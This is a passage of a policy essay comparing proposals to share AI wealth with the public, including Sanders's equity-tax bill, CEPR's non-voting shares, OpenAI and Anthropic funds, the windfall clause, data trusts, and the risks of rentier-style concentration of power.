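Under the Sanders bill, it would be clear in advance that every new company would face the tax once it grew large enough. Unlike a cash-flow tax, the bill would take half of each successful company without sharing the cost of those that fail.

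The tax would also apply after the initial payment. Whenever the company issued more shares, it would have to give the government an equal number to keep the government's stake at half. Suppose a company is worth 100, of which private shareholders own 50, and it wants to raise 10 from new investors for a project. If the project is worth the 10 it costs, the company will be worth 110 and private shareholders will own 55. The new investors need shares worth 10, which leaves the old private shareholders with 45 instead of 50. The project has to be worth 20, twice its cost, for them to break even.

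If the company borrowed the 10 or paid for the project out of profits, it would issue no shares and so wouldn't owe the tax. The rule would push AI companies towards debt, which is dangerous for those that have already promised hundreds of billions of dollars to their suppliers. It would also make it twice as expensive to pay researchers in stock. The government could fix most of these problems by dropping the tax on later share issues and letting its stake shrink as new investors put money in.

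Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that an equity tax would slow AI down, because it dilutes investors and because public shareholders might delay some products. They expect the effect to be tolerable, since AI has driven share prices up so much, and they think the harms of AI are worse. They also mention DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that did well in an economy where the state has a large role in private firms. Its success is some evidence that an active state doesn't prevent good research, but it is very little guide to what happens to investment when a government takes shares without paying. Their own tax is also meant to be much smaller than 50%.

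### A tax or a taking

Companies would certainly sue. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair value when it takes private property for public use, but not when it collects a tax, and it is difficult to tell a taking from a tax.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that new shares dilute the old ones rather than confiscate them. They also show that a tax needn't be paid in money. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in oyster shells. The hardest test for their argument is whether the government is demanding something interchangeable, like cash, or a specific asset. They think publicly traded stock is close enough to cash, but no court has decided this. The argument would work better for Anthropic, whose shares now trade every day, than for OpenAI, which is still private. A 50% stake with board seats also looks much less like cash than a small stake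 without them.

### The government as shareholder

Most critics worry more about who would use the votes than about the money. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who says the government can't be neutral towards companies it partly owns. It would also be buying from them, taxing them and investigating them. DeHaven also objects to the comparison with Norway and Alaska, whose funds come from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

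A government that owns shares in a company it regulates has a conflict of interest, but some governments have managed it. Norway owns two-thirds of Equinor, its largest oil company, and also regulates it, using separate agencies for the two roles. It is unclear whether the US government could keep those roles apart as effectively.

Reason sees a contradiction in the directors' duties. The fund can pay people only if the companies do well, but its directors may put the commission's goals, which include solvency but not profit, ahead of the companies' financial interests. The American Action Forum, another critic on the right, expects the arrangement to slow innovation and leave customers with fewer new products. Sanders would accept some of that. He told reporters that he wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no", including to decisions that would put many people out of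 work. Shareholders may well have a complaint if they lose money because a company delays a dangerous product, but allowing such delays is one of the bill's purposes.

Some of the harshest criticism comes from the left. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) in Washington says an AI wealth fund would give President Trump more power over AI and more chances to reward friends. The bill would let presidents remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect, but CEPR notes that the Supreme Court has said presidents can put whoever they like in charge of any agency except the Federal Reserve, so that protection might not last. CEPR also thinks AI shares are a bubble, and that talk of a fund helps the industry persuade investors that AI will transform the economy. Part of this objection doesn't apply to Sanders's version, because a fund that bought shares with public money could push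 up their prices, but his would get them for free.

CEPR proposes instead to replace the corporate income tax with non-voting shares. Every corporation, not only AI companies, would give the government a stake equal to the tax rate, now 21%. The government would get the same dividends as other shareholders and the same price per share in buybacks, but no say in how the company was run. Companies would have little way to avoid paying, since they can't easily pay other shareholders without paying the government too.

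This plan removes the need to define an AI company, leaves no threshold to avoid, and takes little from owners who already pay their taxes. The revenue also looks plausible. Companies in the S&P 500 paid out about $1.57 trillion in dividends and buybacks in 2024, and 21% of that is $330 billion, compared with the $404 billion that Washington expects from corporate taxes in 2026. But AI developers that pay no dividends and buy back no shares would contribute nothing for now. The plan would also take only as much of an AI windfall as the present tax is supposed to, unless Congress raised the rate.

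### Smaller stakes and voluntary funds

Trump also likes the idea of public shareholding, at least in outline. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund, though the order didn't mention AI. In June 2026 he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become "a partner" in the industry. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that Trump's government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies. The government got about 10% of Intel in exchange for billions in federal grants that the company had been due, but it has no similar grants to trade with OpenAI. Trump was still exploring government stakes later that month, according to Hale (2026) in *'It would make 'em rich'*. As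 far as is publicly known, no AI developer had given the government shares by early December.

OpenAI has come closest to public shareholding. Earlier in 2026 it proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, later described reported talks about giving the government 5% of the company. That stake would be worth $62.5 billion at November's valuation. If a fund paid out 5% of the stake's value each year, every American would get about $9 a year.

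Anthropic has proposed going further, but it would control the money itself. In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If each step is 50% above the last, the fund could hold 15% by the time the company had grown tenfold. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It cannot use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

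The first 5% was worth about $88 billion after Anthropic's first day of trading. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the public has no legal right to the money and no vote on how to spend it. When Anthropic announced the plan, it hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or benefit from it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges together commit about 20% of its shares to public benefit.

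| Proposal | Size | Public's votes | Who benefits | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | Not set, but below control | Yes | The public, directly or through a fund | None, academic proposal |
| Sanders bill | 50% | Yes, through the commission | US residents | Would be law, but stuck in committee |
| CEPR | 21% or more of every corporation | None | US Treasury | None, think-tank proposal |
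| OpenAI's wealth fund | Not set | Not set | US citizens | None, policy paper |
| OpenAI's reported talks | 5% of OpenAI | Not reported | US government | None, talks only |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of Anthropic, possibly rising | None | Whoever the fund chooses | Company commitment |
| Windfall clause | Part of very large profits, no shares | None | People worldwide | Binding on firms that sign |

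The windfall clause is older than the other proposals and works differently, as a contract that AI firms would sign before anyone knew which of them would win. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Signing early costs little because each firm thinks it unlikely that it will ever have to pay. In their example, the rates rise in bands, like income tax. A firm gives away 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of the world's annual output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

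With world output at about $120 trillion, a firm that made $200 billion in a year would owe $800 million, or ten cents per person worldwide. A firm that made $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, or $21 per person. The clause would therefore raise almost nothing unless one company became far more profitable than any in history. A firm that signed in 2020 would have given up little expected profit, because nobody could tell which firms would lead. Signing would cost Anthropic's shareholders more today, because the price they paid for their shares only makes sense if the company earns enormous profits.

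## Effects on the concentration of power

A government could give everybody a share of AI profits and still leave a few people in charge of AI. Three kinds of power could become concentrated. Market power is the ability to raise prices or keep rivals out. Power over AI systems is the ability to decide what they do, what they refuse and whose instructions they follow. Power over the state is influence over laws, officials and, ultimately, the police and the army. One kind often leads to another. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), if the market is concentrated, a few companies will probably make most of the decisions about general-purpose AI.

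Suppose one company supplies nearly all the world's AI, earns $10 trillion a year and gives half of that to Americans in equal shares. Each would get about $14,700 a year. The company could still charge what it liked, and its managers could still decide its models' answers to questions about an election. The dividend would also give the managers more power over the state, because they could threaten to stop the payments if Congress passed a law they disliked, and many voters would probably take their side.

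Chan and colleagues similarly argue that democratising AI means letting people decide together how to use it, and that simply giving everyone access could make it harder for a society to forbid some uses.

### Licence costs and small developers

A licence that costs every developer the same burdens the smallest developers most. News Corp's deal with OpenAI works out at about $50 million a year, or 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue. A start-up with sales of $20 million couldn't pay that with its entire revenue, and researchers who release their models for free have no sales to pay it from. An article in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago, calls the result a "data moat".

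In *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, Peukert (2025) points out that a developer must pay not only the licensing fee but also specialists to negotiate, audit and integrate each agreement, and that a single exclusive contract can lock rivals out of decades of news or research. He expects content owners to consolidate too, because only the largest can negotiate directly with AI companies.

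The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concluded that requiring licences for all training would have an "uneven impact", because the best-funded firms could absorb costs that might be prohibitive for small ones. It counted about 14 major deals in 2024 with content providers whose parent companies are British, all signed by just four AI companies, each of them American.

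Large developers may even benefit from paying for training data. Lemley and Noti-Victor, two American law professors, note that courts deciding whether a use is fair consider whether it harms the market for the original work. Lost licence fees can count as harm if a market for such licences exists or is developing. Each deal that OpenAI or Amazon signs helps create that market and makes courts more likely to order later entrants to pay. Lemley and Noti-Victor admit it is hard to prove that companies sign deals for this reason, since they may simply want to avoid legal uncertainty. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, and both would gain if judges ignored these deals.

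Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, argues that a precedent harms a start-up only if somebody sues it. Suing a start-up of four engineers costs about as much as suing OpenAI, but the start-up would go bankrupt instead of paying. The main plaintiffs have sued almost only rich companies. Jing thinks this could change if collecting societies made enforcement cheap, but she worries more about exclusive deals. Her argument is less reassuring for small developers than it seems, because a start-up that succeeds becomes worth suing.

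Charges for public data also don't apply to the largest platforms' private data. DW reported that the European Commission opened an inquiry into Google in December 2025 and noted that YouTube's rules bar rival developers from training on its videos. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) describes how a large firm's own records, licensed archives, public web pages and synthetic data each add to its advantage. A rival without a platform has to rely on public pages, so charging for them would increase the large firms' advantage.

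The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) argues instead that data isn't a barrier now, because developers can get it free or buy it and because synthetic data reduces how much they need. The small gap between open and closed models supports this, as do UK government figures that put the market for training datasets at about 1% of worldwide AI investment in 2024. But most training text was free when those models were built, so this evidence can't show what would happen if developers had to pay for all of it.

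A good design would avoid most of the problem. Peukert, who belongs to two German collecting societies, recommends a licence available by law to every developer on the same terms, with larger firms paying more. Under India's proposed royalty, developers would owe nothing until they began to sell a model. Takshashila's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) objects that a percentage of worldwide revenue would punish Indian start-ups for growing and might drive them abroad. A threshold would protect small firms, but those just above it could still suffer. If developers can't pass a 5% royalty on to customers, one with a 10% profit margin loses half its profit, while one with a 40% margin loses an eighth. New firms that cut prices to win customers usually have thinner margins.

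### A government that profits from AI

Owning part of an AI company gives a government an interest in high AI profits, including profits that come from a lack of competition. If a single developer can charge nearly 100 for a model that costs it 50, a government that owns half of the company gets nearly 25. If the government brings in a competitor and the price falls to 50, customers gain nearly 50 and the country is better off, but the treasury loses that income and has a gap in its budget.

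Safety rules would create the same conflict. Under Sanders's proposed fund, a rule that reduced the companies' value by 10% would cut everyone's yearly payment by about $100. Voters as well as officials would then have a reason to oppose the rule.

Prospect, a British magazine, suggests that Sam Altman was willing to offer the government 5% of OpenAI because the stake might protect the company from strict regulation or lead to a ban on Chinese competitors. The magazine also points to Norway, which still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic despite its environmental ambitions. That is weak evidence that public ownership leads governments to favour an industry, since countries with privately owned oil companies issue licences too.

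Japan is a better example. The law requires its government to own more than a third of Japan Tobacco, and the finance ministry both oversees the industry and collects the dividends. Japan had no national ban on smoking in restaurants until 2020, and the ban exempted many small bars. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities under US federal environmental laws. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to face a penalty. They were mostly local bodies that governments owned outright, so the effect of a 5% stake in OpenAI could be much smaller.

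A tax on profits also gives the government a financial interest in higher profits. But the American corporate tax covers every industry, so a safety rule that cost AI companies money and saved hospitals money might leave revenue unchanged. A fund that owned only AI shares would bear the AI companies' losses without gaining from the hospitals' savings. This is a good reason to prefer CEPR's plan for a stake in every corporation, whatever one thinks of the rate.

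Voting shares could also check a company's power, since public directors could block a dangerous product even if it was profitable. This is much of the reason Bearer-Friend and Polcz want public directors. But a government has other ways to do this. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention in their LPE Project article that the executive branch forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline at short notice, without owning a share. They present this as a warning about unpredictable government orders, but it also shows that voting shares would add to the power the president already has over AI systems.

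A fund also gives up votes, and therefore influence, whenever it sells shares to raise cash, as Cameron (2026) notes in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a fund with half the stock could sell some regularly without losing influence. That is true for a while, but a fund that started with 50% and sold a twentieth of its holding every year would have about 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty.

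### Oil money and democracy

Governments that rely on taxes need people to work and declare their income, which gives citizens some bargaining power. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, needs its citizens much less. If AI profits replaced wages as the main source of public revenue, rich democracies might come to resemble rentier states.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) provided the best-known evidence on oil and democracy. Across 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after Ross allowed for income and other differences. He found support for several explanations. Oil governments can keep taxes low and spend freely, so people make fewer demands of them, and they can afford larger security forces.

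Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show what oil did, because the two countries would have differed even without it. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800. They found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they relied more on resources, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

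In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data. They argued that foreign companies had taken most of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, and found that oil did hinder democracy after that. If they are right, the danger comes less from having a valuable resource than from the government collecting the money directly. That is awkward for supporters of a public AI fund, who want the government to collect AI money directly.

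Institutions also seem to matter a great deal. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials and a free press, long before it found oil. It still taxes wages heavily, so its government depends on people working.

Alaska is a more awkward exception. It abolished its income tax in 1980 and has lived mostly on oil and investment income since, yet Alaskans can still vote out a governor who cuts their dividend. But Alaska couldn't become a dictatorship anyway, because it is part of a larger democracy. Resource wealth may still do some harm there. *Lessons From Strange Cases* (Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe, 2008) found that American states with more oil and coal had less competitive politics.

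Some rentier states share their income quite widely while sharing almost no power. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Both countries were autocracies throughout the period from 1971 to 2010. Over that time, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's spent money on their people because they feared a revolt.

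### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments pay for schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and companies pay good wages because they need good workers.
2. Once AI does most work better and more cheaply, governments and companies will earn their money from AI instead.
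3. Spending on people will then bring in no return, and countries that keep spending may fall behind those that don't.
4. People will have no work to withhold, so they will depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI.

Drago and Laine expect government reliance on AI wealth to be worse than the resource curse because AI doesn't run out and could also replace officials and soldiers. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes provided 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022. The United States is still far below Norway's level. Corporate taxes make up about 7% of federal revenue, and adding the $350 billion a year that Sanders hopes for would bring the combined share to about 13%.

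One reader, replying to *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions prevent the curse. The same reader finds the scenario implausible because AI would have to become able to do every job and then stop improving before it became dangerous in other ways. The economic half of the resource curse is also in doubt. *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (Frankel, 2026) argues that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway doesn't support the idea that oil and gas necessarily crowd out manufacturing, though this argument concerns growth rather than democracy.

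Pensioners are probably the best counterexample. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. If votes were enough, people without jobs could protect themselves in the same way. But the comparison is imperfect, because pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect to retire one day. There has not yet been a democracy in which almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

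Votes also depend on other people's cooperation, since a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot and clerks who will file the papers, and sometimes they refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) lists security forces and the legal system alongside taxes as areas where states rely on their citizens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems that obeyed one person took over these jobs, and warns that in the extreme case almost all global power could end up with one country, company or individual. Paying people a share of AI wealth would offer little protection against that. Recipients would have more money but also more to lose by opposing whoever paid them.

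Irwin and colleagues conclude that governments should tax AI output soon, before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would itself make governments rely more on AI companies and less on workers. It would therefore help only if it came with rules that a later government couldn't easily undo.

### The power to withhold data

People who supply data might be able to withhold it if they dislike what AI companies do, but people who only receive an equal dividend have nothing to withhold. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how much the threat of withholding data can be worth, and how a payment can remove that threat.

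In the model, a platform sells two creators' work, such as photographs, and images from an AI trained on that work. A creator who leaves takes their data away. If the platform pays nothing for data, it has to keep the price of photographs low enough for both creators to make sales, or the weaker one will leave. Once the platform shares its AI income, both creators stay even if photographs cost more, so the platform raises the price of photographs and steers customers to the AI.

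In a numerical example of the model, the creators' work has quality scores of 0.6 and 0.8, they receive half of the revenue, and taking part costs each of them 5% of their score. The weaker creator sells to about 13% of customers when there is no payment for data. With payment, that creator supplies the AI and sells to no customers, but earns more than five times as much. Luo and colleagues find that compensation makes creators better off and consumers worse off, and that it leads to more displacement as AI improves.

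The threat to leave works in this model because the platform loses a creator's data when the creator leaves. Developers that copied the open web years ago don't face that risk, so their suppliers would have to withhold new work to gain leverage.

In *"Data Strikes"* (2019), Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen tested the effect of such a refusal by removing some users' ratings from a film-recommendation system. A large enough strike made the recommendations considerably worse, but a small one had little effect because the system learned much the same things from the remaining users. Vincent and Hecht later simulated users giving their data to a competitor, in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* (2021). In some cases, data from 20% of users was enough for a small rival to get 80% of the way to the larger company's best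 performance. Helping a competitor may therefore be a better tactic than a strike, at least for recommendation systems. Language models learn from far more varied material, and nobody knows whether the same proportions would hold for them.

Real strikes have had mixed results. In 2024 some Stack Overflow users deleted or defaced their answers to protest the site's deal with OpenAI, and the site restored the answers and suspended accounts. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that stops studios from making them use AI. The screenwriters had a union and were withholding future scripts, which the studios couldn't restore as Stack Overflow had restored its users' answers.

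Synthetic data and training on tasks that a program can check both weaken this kind of bargaining. A developer that improves its model with millions of attempts at mathematics problems doesn't need anyone's permission. Chan and colleagues therefore concluded in 2023 that a data trust should start early, while developers still need people's data, and some of that time has already passed.

Fresh information will probably keep its value longest. Peukert and colleagues found in a large experiment that a personalised news service lost its whole advantage within a day and a half without new data on its readers' clicks. A model can't work out yesterday's election result by practising, and no program can reliably check whether a poem is moving or a doctor's advice was kind. Reporters and skilled experts may therefore still have some leverage when people who wrote old forum posts have none. But their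 interests differ from the public's. A newspaper may well use its leverage to get more money rather than to change how the model behaves.

### Six ways to share, compared

| Measure | Power over markets | Power over AI systems | Power over the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dividend | Little effect; depends on who pays for it | None for the public | Citizens may depend more on whoever pays |
| Data trust | Spreads it if every developer gets the same terms | Some, through conditions on data | Independent trustees spread it; captured ones concentrate it |
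| Collective licence | A flat fee protects incumbents; a share of revenue mostly doesn't | Little; rights holders mainly bargain over price | Little; large publishers may gain influence |
| Rent tax | Little effect if losses count | None | Government relies more on a few firms |
| Voting shares | Government gains from weak competition | Large with a big stake, small with a minority one | Concentrates it in whoever casts the votes |
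| Non-voting shares | Government gains from weak competition | None for the public; managers keep control | Government relies on AI profits but can't run the firms |

Only the data trust could plausibly spread all three, and it is also the hardest to make work.

### Safeguards

An independent board is the usual safeguard against political control. Chan and colleagues would make trustees disclose their funding, ban conflicts of interest and let outside organisations review decisions. They would also finance the trust from its own royalties, so that a government couldn't threaten its budget. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that Sanders's commission follows the model of the Federal Reserve, but, as CEPR warned, it might not get the same protection from presidential control. A board can also be too independent. If nobody could dismiss it and it had votes in every large AI company, it would be a lot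 like the imaginary company that pays a dividend and is accountable to nobody.

Fixing payments in law would make them harder to use as a threat or a bribe, but an ordinary law isn't enough. Alaska's governor vetoed half of the state's dividend, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that even Social Security pensions aren't property, so Congress may reduce them. A formula in a constitution would be much safer, though hard to correct if it proved too generous.

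Non-voting shares would keep a president from running AI companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz object that the public would get money without a say, and that a later administration could cancel a stake that rests only on a private contract. The government could instead hold a share with a veto over a short list of decisions. The one it obtained in US Steel in 2025 lets the president block plant closures and a move of the headquarters. A similar share could cover the release of dangerous models, but someone would have to hold the veto, and at US Steel that was the president.

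Several funds could hold the shares instead of one. Ten funds with 5% each could disagree, provided the same person didn't appoint all their directors. Sweden has long divided its national pension reserves among competing funds and limited each one's votes in any listed company, although it reduced the number of funds from five to three in 2026 to save money. Norway goes further by barring its oil fund from buying shares at home or holding more than 10% of a company's votes. An American fund that followed Norway's rules couldn't own any of OpenAI. It would have to take its AI revenue in cash and invest it abroad, which would also give it less reason to protect American developers.

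None of this would help people in countries without large AI companies. They could receive payments from an American fund, but Congress could stop the payments at any time. An international fund would be harder for one country to close, though one country might still dominate it. At the International Monetary Fund, votes roughly follow each country's financial contribution, and the United States has about 16% of them, enough to block any decision that needs 85%. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI sales where the customers are, which would give each government its own revenue but no say over how the models behave.
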